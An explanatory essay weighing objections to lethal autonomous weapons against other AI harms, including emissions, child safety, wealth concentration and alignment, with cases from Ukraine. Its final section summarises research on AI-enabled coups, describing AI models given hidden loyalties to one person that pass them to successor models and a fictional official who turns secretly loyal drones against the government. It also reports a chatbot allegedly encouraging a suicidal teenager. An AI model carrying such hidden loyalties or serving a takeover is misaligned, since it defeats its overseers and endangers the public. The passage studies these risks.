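# How concern about lethal autonomous weapons relates to other AI harm priorities

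## What is an autonomous weapon, and which other AI harms is it compared with?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without any further human decision. United Nations diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and campaigners call them "killer robots". Governments have discussed them in Geneva for twelve years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or harm people indiscriminately. The treaty's 128 states parties decide by consensus. In November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), they gave themselves two years to draft an instrument but did not settle whether it will be legally binding.

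In a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) cited unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability when someone breaks the law as reasons to oppose these weapons. Other people who worry about AI start with the electricity that data centres use, what chatbots and image generators do to children, or profits that go to a handful of owners. These concerns could be parts of one large worry about AI or rival worries, depending on what each is about.

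### What happens after activation

A weapon is autonomous in the relevant sense only if nobody picks its target between the time a person switches it on and the time it applies force. Advanced flight control alone does not make a weapon autonomous.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains how an autonomous weapon works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signature, and it strikes when the readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the outline of a type of military vehicle. The user knows the profile and roughly where the weapon is operating, but not which object or person it will hit, or exactly when. A weapon can work this way without AI. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since a person lays a landmine and a footstep or a wheel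 sets it off.

The US Defense Department's policy uses similar words, covering weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the CCW's group of governmental experts wrote of systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator carrying out those tasks. The addition of "identify" may matter, because a mine hardly identifies anything. The group also noted that a system still fits its description if an operator has set the parameters of the target. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

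Three kinds of system sit close enough to cause confusion.

A person chooses the target of a remotely piloted drone and usually steers it. A drone that steers itself at the end is harder to classify. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. A pilot flew it with a control stick, selected an old car moving along a dirt road, waited for a red flash showing that the camera had locked on, and let go. The onboard computer, which can take over for the last 500 metres, flew the drone to the car. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Under the ICRC's definition, it does not make the drone an autonomous weapon, because the drone only locks on to a target that a person has already picked.

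A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a person, who still decides. The best-known examples are Lavender and The Gospel, which Israel's military uses, according to +972 Magazine and the Guardian. According to the summary of their reporting in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the two systems generate and rank targets for a human to approve. The Israeli military rejects this description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Even on the journalists' account, these are not autonomous weapons, because a human approves the targets, although the quality of that control may be poor if the person approves a long list in a hurry.

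The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships automatically shoots at incoming missiles, and navies have relied on guns of this type for decades. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on AI in combat, classes it as a weapon that selects and engages targets on its own, because sailors may be able to intervene but cannot monitor and react at anything like its speed. The ICRC likewise counts such close-in guns as autonomous weapons, or as weapons with an autonomous mode. By these classifications, militaries already have autonomous weapons. Phalanx is distinctive because navies use it against missiles, from a ship, with a crew watching.

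Much of the literature classifies these systems by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. An in-the-loop weapon cannot fire without a person, an on-the-loop weapon acts on its own but a person can intervene, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs nobody after activation. These labels are useful, but Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that they are not agreed legal categories, and *Warfare* acknowledges that the difference between "on" and "out of" is one of degree. For example, a commander can still switch off a sentry gun that fires on its own. Weapons are easier to classify by whether a person or the machine chose the target.

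### What is known about present use

Most autonomous weapons in service resemble Phalanx. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use them only against missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator who can call off an attack. Mines are the obvious exception. Today's argument is about a newer use, in which a cheap mobile weapon selects targets in populated areas.

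There is more evidence from Ukraine than from anywhere else. Russia and Ukraine both routinely use last-mile autonomy, largely because jamming cuts the radio link to so many drones before they reach their targets. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human still decides whether to use the technology. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a typical case from November 2025, in which a Ukrainian drone lost its link but still struck the target an operator had already selected, probably a Russian tank. There are no reliable counts, but the reports that Salon draws on suggest that drones with any autonomous targeting, navigation or guidance are a small percentage of the millions both sides have launched.

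On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One missed the station, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone's software had chosen its target, most likely propane tanks.

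Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, lists the evidence Ukrainian specialists found. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The memory was unencrypted, so the specialists could read the stored terrain images and the code that specified which objects the drone would recognise and attack.

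The missing antenna does not prove that the drone chose its own target, since, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI* observes, a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. The code is much stronger evidence, because a drone that only flies to a set of coordinates does not need software that recognises propane tanks. But outsiders have only the Ukrainian specialists' word for what the code contains, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Ukrainian officials showed the Times reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considers the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, though in Rzeczpospolita's account she adds the condition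 that the findings hold up.

Even if they do, what the machine chose is open to argument. Salon concludes that people selected the petrol station as the target area and the software selected the final aim point, and treats this as a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting. If "the target" was the station, the drone did something close to last-mile guidance, but if it was whatever object near the station matched the profile, the drone was an autonomous weapon. The second reading fits the definitions better, because nobody had marked a particular tank and, under the experts' draft, setting parameters in advance does not take a system out of the category. Still, the choice was narrow, and saying that "the drone decided whom to kill" would overstate it.

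Several other reports establish less than their headlines suggest:

- The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion piece, has Ukrainian Hornet drones striking supply routes in Mariupol "without human intervention". It also describes them as programmed to lock on to targets, and people may well have chosen those targets beforehand.
- Russia's V2U drone, on Ukrainian analysis of recovered examples, has the equipment to select targets by itself, and examples recovered in late 2025 lacked the communications gear an operator would need. That is good evidence of what the drone can do. It does not identify a strike in which the drone did it.
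- iDNES.cz's *AI drony samy určí, kdo zemře* recounts a Ukrainian test some two years earlier, in which about ten drones flew three to five kilometres to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and then switched to a mode in which AI finds and hits targets. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, for the Swiss outlet Watson, reports what looks like the same test and adds that it killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry. If so, the first deaths came well before Zaporizhzhia and on the other side, but neither article offers the kind of physical evidence that the Zaporizhzhia investigators described.

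Ukraine's position is a little unclear. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reports that military officials maintain that people still decide on lethal force. But the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. No one has reported deaths from those tests.

There is little evidence of autonomous targeting outside Ukraine. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, mentions concern about weapons with varying levels of autonomy in Sudan and the Middle East, but names no strike in which a machine selected the target. The reporting on Lavender and The Gospel in Gaza describes software that advises people. Autonomous targeting has probably killed people in Ukraine, but nobody outside the armies involved knows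 how often.

### The other three concerns

Training and running AI models takes electricity, and generating that electricity from coal or gas releases carbon dioxide and other pollutants. These emissions harm people who may never use AI, both those exposed to a warming climate and those who live near power plants that run longer to meet data centres' demand. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, a rise of about 17 per cent. Those totals also include film streaming, banking and other uses, so they are an upper limit on how much AI used in data centres.

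Child safety covers two kinds of harm with different victims. Chatbots can draw a child into long, intimate conversations and give harmful replies when the child is most vulnerable. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Image and video generators let offenders make child sexual abuse material, sometimes from ordinary photographs of real children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The count depends on where its analysts looked, but changes in how they searched can't plausibly explain such a large increase.

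Wealth concentration means that income and ownership from AI go mainly to a few people or firms. It hurts workers who lose bargaining power as software takes over their tasks, and anyone who owns no part of the companies that gain. It happens because advanced AI needs chips, data centres and models that few firms can afford to build, and those firms collect the returns. In October 2025 Nvidia, which makes a large share of the chips behind advanced AI, became the first company worth $5 trillion. This suggests that wealth is concentrating but doesn't prove it, since pension funds hold Nvidia shares as well as billionaires. Power concentration is different because it means that a few people, firms or governments gain control over others, whether or not they get rich.

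### Alignment, misalignment and misuse

Other terms classify AI harms by how they come about. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system act as the people responsible for it intend. Engineers at The Fourth Law face a small version of this problem with the Lupynis drone. They trained its neural network on hours of combat footage to recognise tanks, light armoured vehicles and other objects. They then have to make sure the drone stays on the vehicle the pilot marked and does not drift to a similar one beside it.

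Misalignment occurs when a system pursues or does something other than what its makers or operators intend. For example, a drone trained on footage in which nearly every tank was muddy and crossing a field might attack a muddy tractor, which its makers never wanted. The miss in Zaporizhzhia may also count in a broad sense, if the operators were aiming for the propane tanks and the drone hit an apartment wall, though nobody has shown whether the recognition software, the steering or the wind was to blame.

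Misuse is harm people cause with a system that works as they intend. If the same drone had hit the propane tanks and killed the drivers filling their cars, it would have done what its operators sent it to do, and better engineering would have made the attack deadlier.

Only some of the other concerns fit these terms. An offender who generates abuse images is misusing a tool, while a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager is doing something its makers did not intend. Emissions fit neither term well, because a data centre uses power whether or not its models work as intended.

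### Four ways two concerns can be related

People who say two AI concerns "go together" may mean any of four things, and each can be true while the other three are false.

They may mean that one concern logically implies the other. For example, someone who holds that software must never trigger lethal force against a person has to, to be consistent, object to police robots that do so as well as military drones. Only argument can test this implication, because it holds even if no police force owns such a robot and the person has never thought about the police.

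People who say two AI harms are related may mean that one causes the other. For example, if a defence ministry rents a data centre to train targeting software and a gas plant runs longer to supply it, the weapons programme has added to emissions. This is true even if nobody worries about both harms, efforts to address them never compete for the same money, and people oppose the weapon only because of how it kills. Establishing such a link requires records of what was built and what it consumed.

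Or they may mean that the same people hold both worries. A father with a son at the front and a daughter who talks to a chatbot every night may worry about both drones and chatbots, without one worry displacing the other. Drones did not cause the chatbot's replies, and no principle connects the two fears. Surveys can detect this pattern, but they cannot show that the worries are logically connected.

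The last possibility is that the two concerns compete for a limited resource such as attention, money or parliamentary time. Suppose a committee has one sitting left before the summer, with time for either a bill on children's chatbots or a motion on autonomous weapons. One will have to wait until autumn, even though different members back each, neither harm contributes to the other, and supporting the bill commits nobody to a view on the motion.

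## Does objecting to autonomous weapons commit anyone to the other concerns?

It depends on the objection. People oppose autonomous weapons for at least five reasons, and each rests on a general premise that anyone who holds it must also accept in other cases. Someone who objects because nobody has shown that these weapons work reliably should also be suspicious of other dangerous products that nobody has shown to be reliable. But the objection that a machine must not decide to kill implies nothing about machines that don't kill anyone.

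The broader the premise, the more it covers and the easier it is to refute. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, three philosophers who object to these weapons, complained that most earlier objections would also condemn driverless cars, according to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog essay about their work. A campaigner who wants to unite everyone worried about AI in one coalition might see that breadth as an advantage.

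### Machines should not decide to kill

Many opponents believe that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) cites Christof Heyns, formerly the UN's investigator of unlawful executions, who called the use of unmanned systems for force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Human Rights Watch objects that such weapons reduce their targets to data points and cannot respect the value of a life, because they are not alive. The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, gives the idea a more careful form. In outline:

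1. Nobody may use lethal force unless a human being has considered that use of force and decided on it.
2. An autonomous weapon uses lethal force without a human being doing so.
3. So nobody may use one against people, however well it performs.

Asaro separates whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably well from whether it should make them at all. His example is the legal test for attacking a civilian who joins in the fighting. The civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be designed to support one side against the other. A soldier applying this test has to work out what someone is trying to do and how it fits into the battle. Asaro thinks the law requires this deliberation, not only the right answer. Humans can fail this standard too, and he warns that a poorly trained person who has to approve targets from a list on a screen, with no time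 to think, may be no better than an automaton.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reach a similar conclusion with two other arguments. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so nobody can program it. This argument looks weaker than it did in 2015, because engineers now train recognition systems on examples, as they did for the Lupynis drone, instead of writing out every rule. But recognising a tank is very different from judging whether to kill its crew. The second argument is that soldiers must act for the right reasons, and a machine does not act for reasons at all, even when it makes the choice a good soldier would make.

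The "right reasons" argument can favour a soldier who attacks the wrong target more often than a machine would. *Should we stop killer robots* imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who does so 20 per cent of the time, because he is slow and misreads the battlefield, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. Preferring the soldier for his motives means accepting fifteen more wrong targets in every hundred attacks. Real soldiers also act from hatred or revenge. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) concludes that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one.

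None of this affects Asaro's objection, since he would reject the machine at any error rate. The best reply to him is that ordinary weapons do not meet his standard either. A gunner who shells a trench 20 kilometres away has not considered the men in it one by one. In *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) call the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a human kills a combatant.

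Asaro could answer that the gunner chose that trench at that moment. But a commander who releases a drone over one trench for ten minutes, knowing that only soldiers are there, has made almost the same choice. The objection therefore seems strong against a weapon that roams over a city for a day but weak against one confined to a small area for a short time. Sparrow (2016) makes a related argument in *Robots and respect*, that the objection is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, whether it shows disrespect depends largely on what people conventionally take the use of such a weapon to express. He still thinks that is enough to justify a ban.

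Asaro extends his premise to police, border guards and prison guards who might use such weapons, and suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated eviction, deportation or refusal of healthcare. These commitments are broad but hardly overlap with the other AI concerns. Data centre emissions, Nvidia's share price and a chatbot's bad advice to a child don't involve a machine deciding about anyone's rights, though the objection would cover software that decided whether to take a child from her parents. The objection applies even to a perfectly reliable weapon, so it implies nothing about alignment.

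### They will break the laws of war

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The objection runs:

1. Nobody may use a weapon that cannot meet these requirements in the place where they plan to use it.
2. Autonomous weapons cannot meet them, or at least nobody has shown that they can.
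3. So nobody may use them yet.

Sparrow's examples show why the task is harder than recognising shapes. A weapon that targets armed men has to distinguish an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Even if it can, the man with the rifle may not be a combatant, because in many places men carry guns as a matter of honour. A tank may be decommissioned and sitting in a playground with children climbing on it. A soldier may be trying to surrender. Judging whether an attack would be excessive also requires knowing what destroying the target would achieve and whether there is a less destructive way to achieve it.

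The roboticist Ronald Arkin replies that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who do all of this badly. By Sparrow's account, Arkin's reasons are mostly practical. A robot can risk waiting to fire until it is surer of its target, because nobody dies if it is destroyed. It may have better sensors, it combines information faster, and it feels neither fear nor anger. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would block any attack it classified as forbidden. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he expects robots eventually to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous robotic weapons could reduce civilian casualties* presents the strongest version of his claim, that there may then be a moral imperative to use them.

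*Crimes of dispassion* answers that the case for more humane killing machines too often depends on an idealised picture of how militaries would use them. Sparrow also thinks Arkin underestimates how hard the engineering is. But he concedes that restricting a weapon to a narrow setting makes the problem much easier, and that none of the criticisms of autonomous weapons' ability to tell targets apart shows that they inherently lack it. That concession seems right, so someone who opposes autonomous weapons only because they make mistakes should drop the objection for any weapon that passes a good enough test in the setting where it will operate. How close current weapons come to passing is a separate, empirical question.

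Stated generally, the premise is that nobody should release a dangerous product on people before showing that it is reliable enough. It also applies to a company that offers children a chatbot without testing how it responds to a suicidal 14-year-old. Anyone who accepts the premise is also committed to caring about alignment, at least as a means, because a weapon that attacks a muddy tractor when its operators intended it to attack tanks is misaligned, and the attack may be illegal. Alignment wouldn't be enough, because a commander could intend a massacre and use an aligned weapon to carry it out.

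The reliability premise has no bearing on wealth concentration and little on emissions, since a gas plant that powers a data centre can run reliably and still pollute. However, some people hold this objection because they think bystanders should not bear extra risk for someone else's gain. That broader premise could well cover the people living beside the plant.

### Nobody answers for the deaths

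Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime, but here it is unclear whom they should charge. Sparrow's argument is:

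1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills wrongly, nobody can.
3. So it is unethical to use such weapons.

The second premise is controversial, and Sparrow defends it by ruling out each candidate for blame. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns from experience will also do things they could not predict, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander gave an order, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, the order did not determine what it did. The machine cannot be held responsible because nobody can punish it. Punishment requires suffering, and a machine that could suffer in a morally significant way would be a kind of person, so sending it to die in place of a soldier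 would still sacrifice a person. Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to be blamed.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them kill. Joseph Kony, who led the group, and the adults under him were clearly responsible. Anyone who gives a lethal tool to someone not competent to use it is negligent at best, and is responsible for the result. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* points out that, with any weapon that exists today, somebody decided to switch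 it on.

This reply works well when the failure was foreseeable, as Kony's crimes were, but less well when an officer uses a thoroughly tested weapon within its limits and it does something no one anticipated. Simpson and Müller accept that in some such cases nobody is to blame, but they compare them to the collapse of a well-built bridge in a once-in-300-years flood. The deaths are a tragedy, but people go on building bridges. Sparrow also limits his claim, comparing the autonomous weapons of 2007 to artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. By that standard, the drones in Zaporizhzhia leave no gap in responsibility, because their code listed what to attack and somebody launched them.

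Sparrow's premise that someone must be responsible for deaths is about war, but it is natural to extend it to any machine that can cause a death. The objector should then insist that someone answer for what a chatbot tells a child. Adam Raine's parents have sued OpenAI over his death, so in that case there is at least a candidate for responsibility. The premise also supports alignment, because a commander is clearly responsible for a weapon that does what he or she intends. The premise has no bearing on who gets rich from AI. Whether it applies to emissions is doubtful. Nobody can trace a death in a heatwave to one data centre, but that is because millions of people each contributed a little, not because a machine acted on its own.

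### War becomes easier to start and escalates

This objection concerns what states will do once they have these weapons. Asaro argues that sending machines puts fewer of a government's own soldiers at risk, which makes going to war politically easier. He also argues that weapons that fire without human approval may start or widen a conflict that no leader wanted. He compares this to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs accelerated a 1,000-point (9 per cent) fall in the Dow Jones index.

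1. States should not adopt weapons that make wars considerably more likely or harder to contain.
2. Autonomous weapons do this, by making war cheaper for the attacker and by reacting to one another faster than people can intervene.
3. So states should not adopt them.

*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists proliferation, arms races and escalation as strategic concerns, separate from the ethical ones. That seems sensible, since whether these concerns are justified depends on how governments and machines will behave.

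The objection that autonomous weapons make it easier for governments to go to war would also count against body armour, cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, which all protect the side that has them. Few people want soldiers to die so that their governments will hesitate to fight. Cheap weapons also help countries that are defending themselves. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave most of this problem in place, because remotely piloted aircraft already keep pilots out of danger.

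Escalation is harder to dismiss, because it comes from the autonomy itself. A defender of the weapons could propose that humans approve any attack likely to widen a war, but Sparrow's 2007 paper explains why such a rule might not last. Battles keep getting faster, radio links are vulnerable, and a weapon that needs human approval will tend to lose to one that doesn't. Once one country drops the requirement, the others have a strong reason to follow.

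Someone who worries that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage believes that technology should not remove the obstacles that keep people from doing harm. Image generators clearly remove such obstacles, because an offender who once needed access to a child, or considerable skill, to produce abuse images now needs a photograph and some software. The objector should care about that, but isn't committed to any view about chatbots that give children bad advice. Someone who worries about arms races could also object to companies building data centres mainly because their rivals are, and therefore to some of the resulting emissions. That is a stretch, since a premise about war need not cover commercial competition. Neither worry commits anyone to a view about how AI's profits should be divided.

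Whether objecting to autonomous weapons gives someone a reason to care about alignment depends on which of the two mechanisms worries them. Anyone worried about escalation has a reason to want alignment, because a weapon that starts a battle its commanders did not want is misaligned. But better alignment would not increase what a government stands to lose by going to war, and a government whose weapons do exactly what it wants would have even less reason to hesitate.

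### Rulers no longer need soldiers' consent

In 2005 Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command listed the advantages of military robots. They are not afraid, he said, and "They don't forget their orders." *Warfare* quotes this as the military case for autonomy. It could equally be the case against it, if the person giving the orders is a dictator who wants to clear a square full of protesters. MacIntosh mentions a neighbouring objection, that autonomous weapons will destabilise democracy. The argument can go like this:

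1. Rulers who want to use force unjustly need many people to carry it out, and the chance that those people will refuse is a check worth keeping.
2. Autonomous weapons let rulers use force without those people.
3. So rulers should not have them, at least not in numbers that could replace an army or a police force.

One reply is that soldiers are a poor check. They have carried out many massacres, and armies sometimes disobey and overthrow elected governments. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines said they would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. These figures give some reason to doubt that soldiers would uphold the law, although keeping quiet about a crime is different from agreeing to commit one.

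A better reply is that machines do not remove the need for consent entirely. Dubber and Lazar (2025) note in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a physical weapon depends on fuel, ammunition and maintenance, most of which people still supply for now. Mechanics can refuse, as soldiers can. But there are fewer of them, they are further from the victims, and a ruler can choose them for loyalty, so this reply weakens the objection without defeating it. Arkin's governor doesn't help much either. Someone could program a machine to refuse unlawful orders, but the ruler would probably control the programmers.

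This objection is most closely related to the concern about wealth. If it is dangerous for a ruler to be able to ignore soldiers, it may also be dangerous for a few owners to be able to ignore workers, who can no longer win anything by striking once software does their jobs. But the shared premise is about power, so someone could accept it and not mind billionaires, provided that their money did not buy control over other people. The premise is unrelated to emissions and child safety.

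This objector fears a weapon that faithfully carries out its owner's intentions. A promise to align weapons with their operators' wishes is therefore no reassurance, and may be a threat.

### What follows from each objection

The table gives the result for each objection in its ordinary form, with broader readings marked by "only if".

| Objection | Emissions | Child safety | Wealth concentration | Alignment |
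|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines should not decide to kill | No commitment | Only if a machine rules on a child's rights | No commitment | No commitment, because the objection applies to a perfectly reliable weapon |
| They will break the laws of war | Only if the premise covers any extra risk to bystanders | Yes, for chatbots that companies release to children before showing they are reliable | No commitment | Yes, as one means to reliability |
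| Nobody answers for the deaths | Only if the premise covers harms with millions of small contributors | Yes, someone must answer for what a chatbot tells a child | No commitment | Yes, because the commander of an aligned weapon is plainly responsible |
| War becomes easier to start and escalates | Only if the premise covers commercial races | Yes, for image generators that make an offence cheaper | No commitment | Yes for escalation, no for cheap war |
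| Rulers no longer need soldiers' consent | No commitment | No commitment | Yes, where wealth brings power over others | Alignment with the ruler makes the harm worse |

Someone who holds several objections at once takes on the commitments of each. Human Rights Watch, for instance, objects to both dehumanisation and discriminatory errors. But even holding all five objections in their ordinary form doesn't commit anyone to concern about emissions. Emissions may still be important, but that needs a separate argument.

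A "yes" under alignment also covers less than it might seem to, because a person can want drones that stay on target without having any opinion about superintelligence. Dubber and Lazar complain that AI safety researchers worry mostly about losing control of a future superintelligence, while military ethicists worry about physical weapons. A physical weapon that goes rogue does limited damage before it runs out of fuel or ammunition, which makes it more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. They think software weapons are different because these can copy themselves.

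### Malfunction and intended function

Much of the pattern in the table depends on whether a harm happens when a system fails or when it works as intended. Failures include misalignment and broken sensors. A system that works as intended can still cause harm through misuse, or through by-products that the people responsible for it accept.

Emissions and wealth concentration mostly result from AI working as intended. A company that earns a fortune from its models, for instance, is doing what its shareholders hoped. Weapons can cause harm either by working as intended or by malfunctioning, and so can products that endanger children. A chatbot that encourages suicide is malfunctioning, while an image generator that makes abuse material is doing what its user wants.

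Better engineering fixes malfunctions but does little to address other objections to autonomous weapons. People who object because the weapons might malfunction therefore have a reason to fund testing and alignment research. Anyone who objects even to weapons that work perfectly will have to look to law or politics.

Some cases are hard to classify. Simpson and Müller discuss the malaria drug mefloquine, and suppose that regulators accept hallucinations in up to one patient in 1,000. If a patient named Andy hallucinates, nobody wanted that to happen to him, but it doesn't show that the drug has failed, because the regulators had already accepted hallucinations at that rate.

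Suppose a defence ministry approves a ground robot on the understanding that it may attack one civilian for every 100 combatants, a rate Simpson and Müller use as an illustration. The robot mistakes a farmer's long-handled hoe for a rifle and kills him. The engineers would call this a malfunction, while the ministry would say the robot is performing to specification. Both are right, because the engineers are describing the robot's choice of target and the ministry is describing the error rate it approved. No one intended the farmer's death, but the ministry did accept that about one attack in a hundred would be on a civilian.

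The distinction holds as long as one specifies whose decision is at issue. Engineers can reduce the error rate, but whether a given rate is acceptable is a moral and political judgement that alignment research cannot settle. A company makes the same kind of judgement when it releases a chatbot knowing that it will say something dangerous in one of every million conversations with teenagers. Calling the dangerous reply a "glitch" would hide that someone had accepted the risk.

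Simpson and Müller propose a test for the rate. Civilians on the other side must face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. An example from the philosopher James Lenman shows the reason for the first condition. Each of 20 million people faces a one in 500,000 chance of death, so 40 will probably die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another reduces the risk to one in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to one in 100,000 for the remaining million. Only 11 die (one from the large group and ten from the small), but the million face five times the danger so that others can be safer. Many people find this unfair, even though it saves more lives. Simpson and Müller think killer robots could avoid the unfairness if they lowered the risk to enemy civilians as well as to their own side's soldiers.

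### "If you cared about that, you would care about this"

Critics often tell people who campaign against one AI harm that they should care about another, for example that anyone who really valued human life would worry about data centres as much as drones. To show that a campaigner is inconsistent, and not just complain about their priorities, a critic has to identify a premise the campaigner holds, show that the neglected harm falls under it, and show that the campaigner denies this without pointing to a relevant difference. Pointing out that the campaigner values human life is rarely enough, because almost everyone does, and the campaigner's actual premise is usually narrower. Someone who objects to machines deciding to kill, for instance, can reply that data centres don't make decisions.

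People who make this charge also tend to confuse ranking a harm lower with denying it. A nurse who treats a severe burn before a broken wrist still thinks the wrist needs treatment. A lawyer who spent ten years on the landmine treaty may work only on autonomous weapons because that is where she is useful, while agreeing that chatbots harm children and voting for candidates who would regulate chatbots. Someone can even give all their money to one cause and still think the others are serious, because if the first €100 does the most good there, the next €100 may well do so too.

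Even a valid charge of inconsistency does not settle which belief should go, so it does not show that autonomous weapons are acceptable. If a campaigner opposes them for a reason that would also condemn artillery, she can either start opposing artillery or drop that reason for opposing autonomous weapons. Jenkins and Purves would presumably prefer that she drop the reason.

Still, the charge of inconsistency is sometimes correct. It would apply to an executive who signs an open letter against autonomous weapons because nobody has tested them properly, while his company sells an untested companion chatbot to 12-year-olds. He would be right that a chatbot is less dangerous than a bomb, but that justifies a less demanding test rather than no test.

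A subtler inconsistency is to accept an argument in one case and reject it in the other. Suppose someone dismisses Arkin's argument on the grounds that no number of lives saved can excuse a machine that kills a civilian by mistake, but says that a few tragedies involving chatbots are acceptable because most teenagers benefit. That person has to explain why total benefits can justify rare deaths in one case but not the other. One possible difference is that the teenagers chose to use the chatbot and the civilians didn't choose the war, but that is not a very good justification when the users are children.

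The charge can even apply to emissions. Someone may oppose autonomous weapons because they shift danger from soldiers onto foreign civilians who gain nothing from the war. A family living beside a gas plant that runs longer to supply a data centre also takes on extra risk for other people's benefit, much like the million people in Lenman's example. The extra risk may be tiny, and the family may use AI too. Those are good reasons to rank the harm far below a drone strike, but anyone who opposes autonomous weapons on this ground cannot consistently say that the family has no complaint.

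## Do these harms cause or worsen one another?

Autonomous weapons may add to data centre emissions whether or not opponents of the weapons care about data centres. Showing that one harm causes or worsens another requires a mechanism and evidence that the mechanism has operated. For most links between autonomous weapons and other AI harms, that evidence is weaker than the explanation of how the link would work.

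### Weapons and power concentration

A dictator depends on generals who could betray him by staging a coup or by keeping their troops in barracks while an uprising removes him. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) starts from the problem that armed forces strong enough to protect a state are also strong enough to threaten it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could free a ruler, or someone who wants to become one, from depending on soldiers, civil servants and workers, because AI systems could do their jobs and obey one person. A head of state might push for military systems that obey his commands even when they break the law. A company executive might build a hidden loyalty into one AI model, which would pass it on to later models once AI systems design their own successors. Or someone with sole access to a model that is far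 better than its rivals at hacking might take over machines the army already owns.

In their fictional scenario, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a US government AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and these systems make the drones and tanks that the army buys secretly loyal to him. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. He would not need the whole army, since past plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could stop other forces from intervening.

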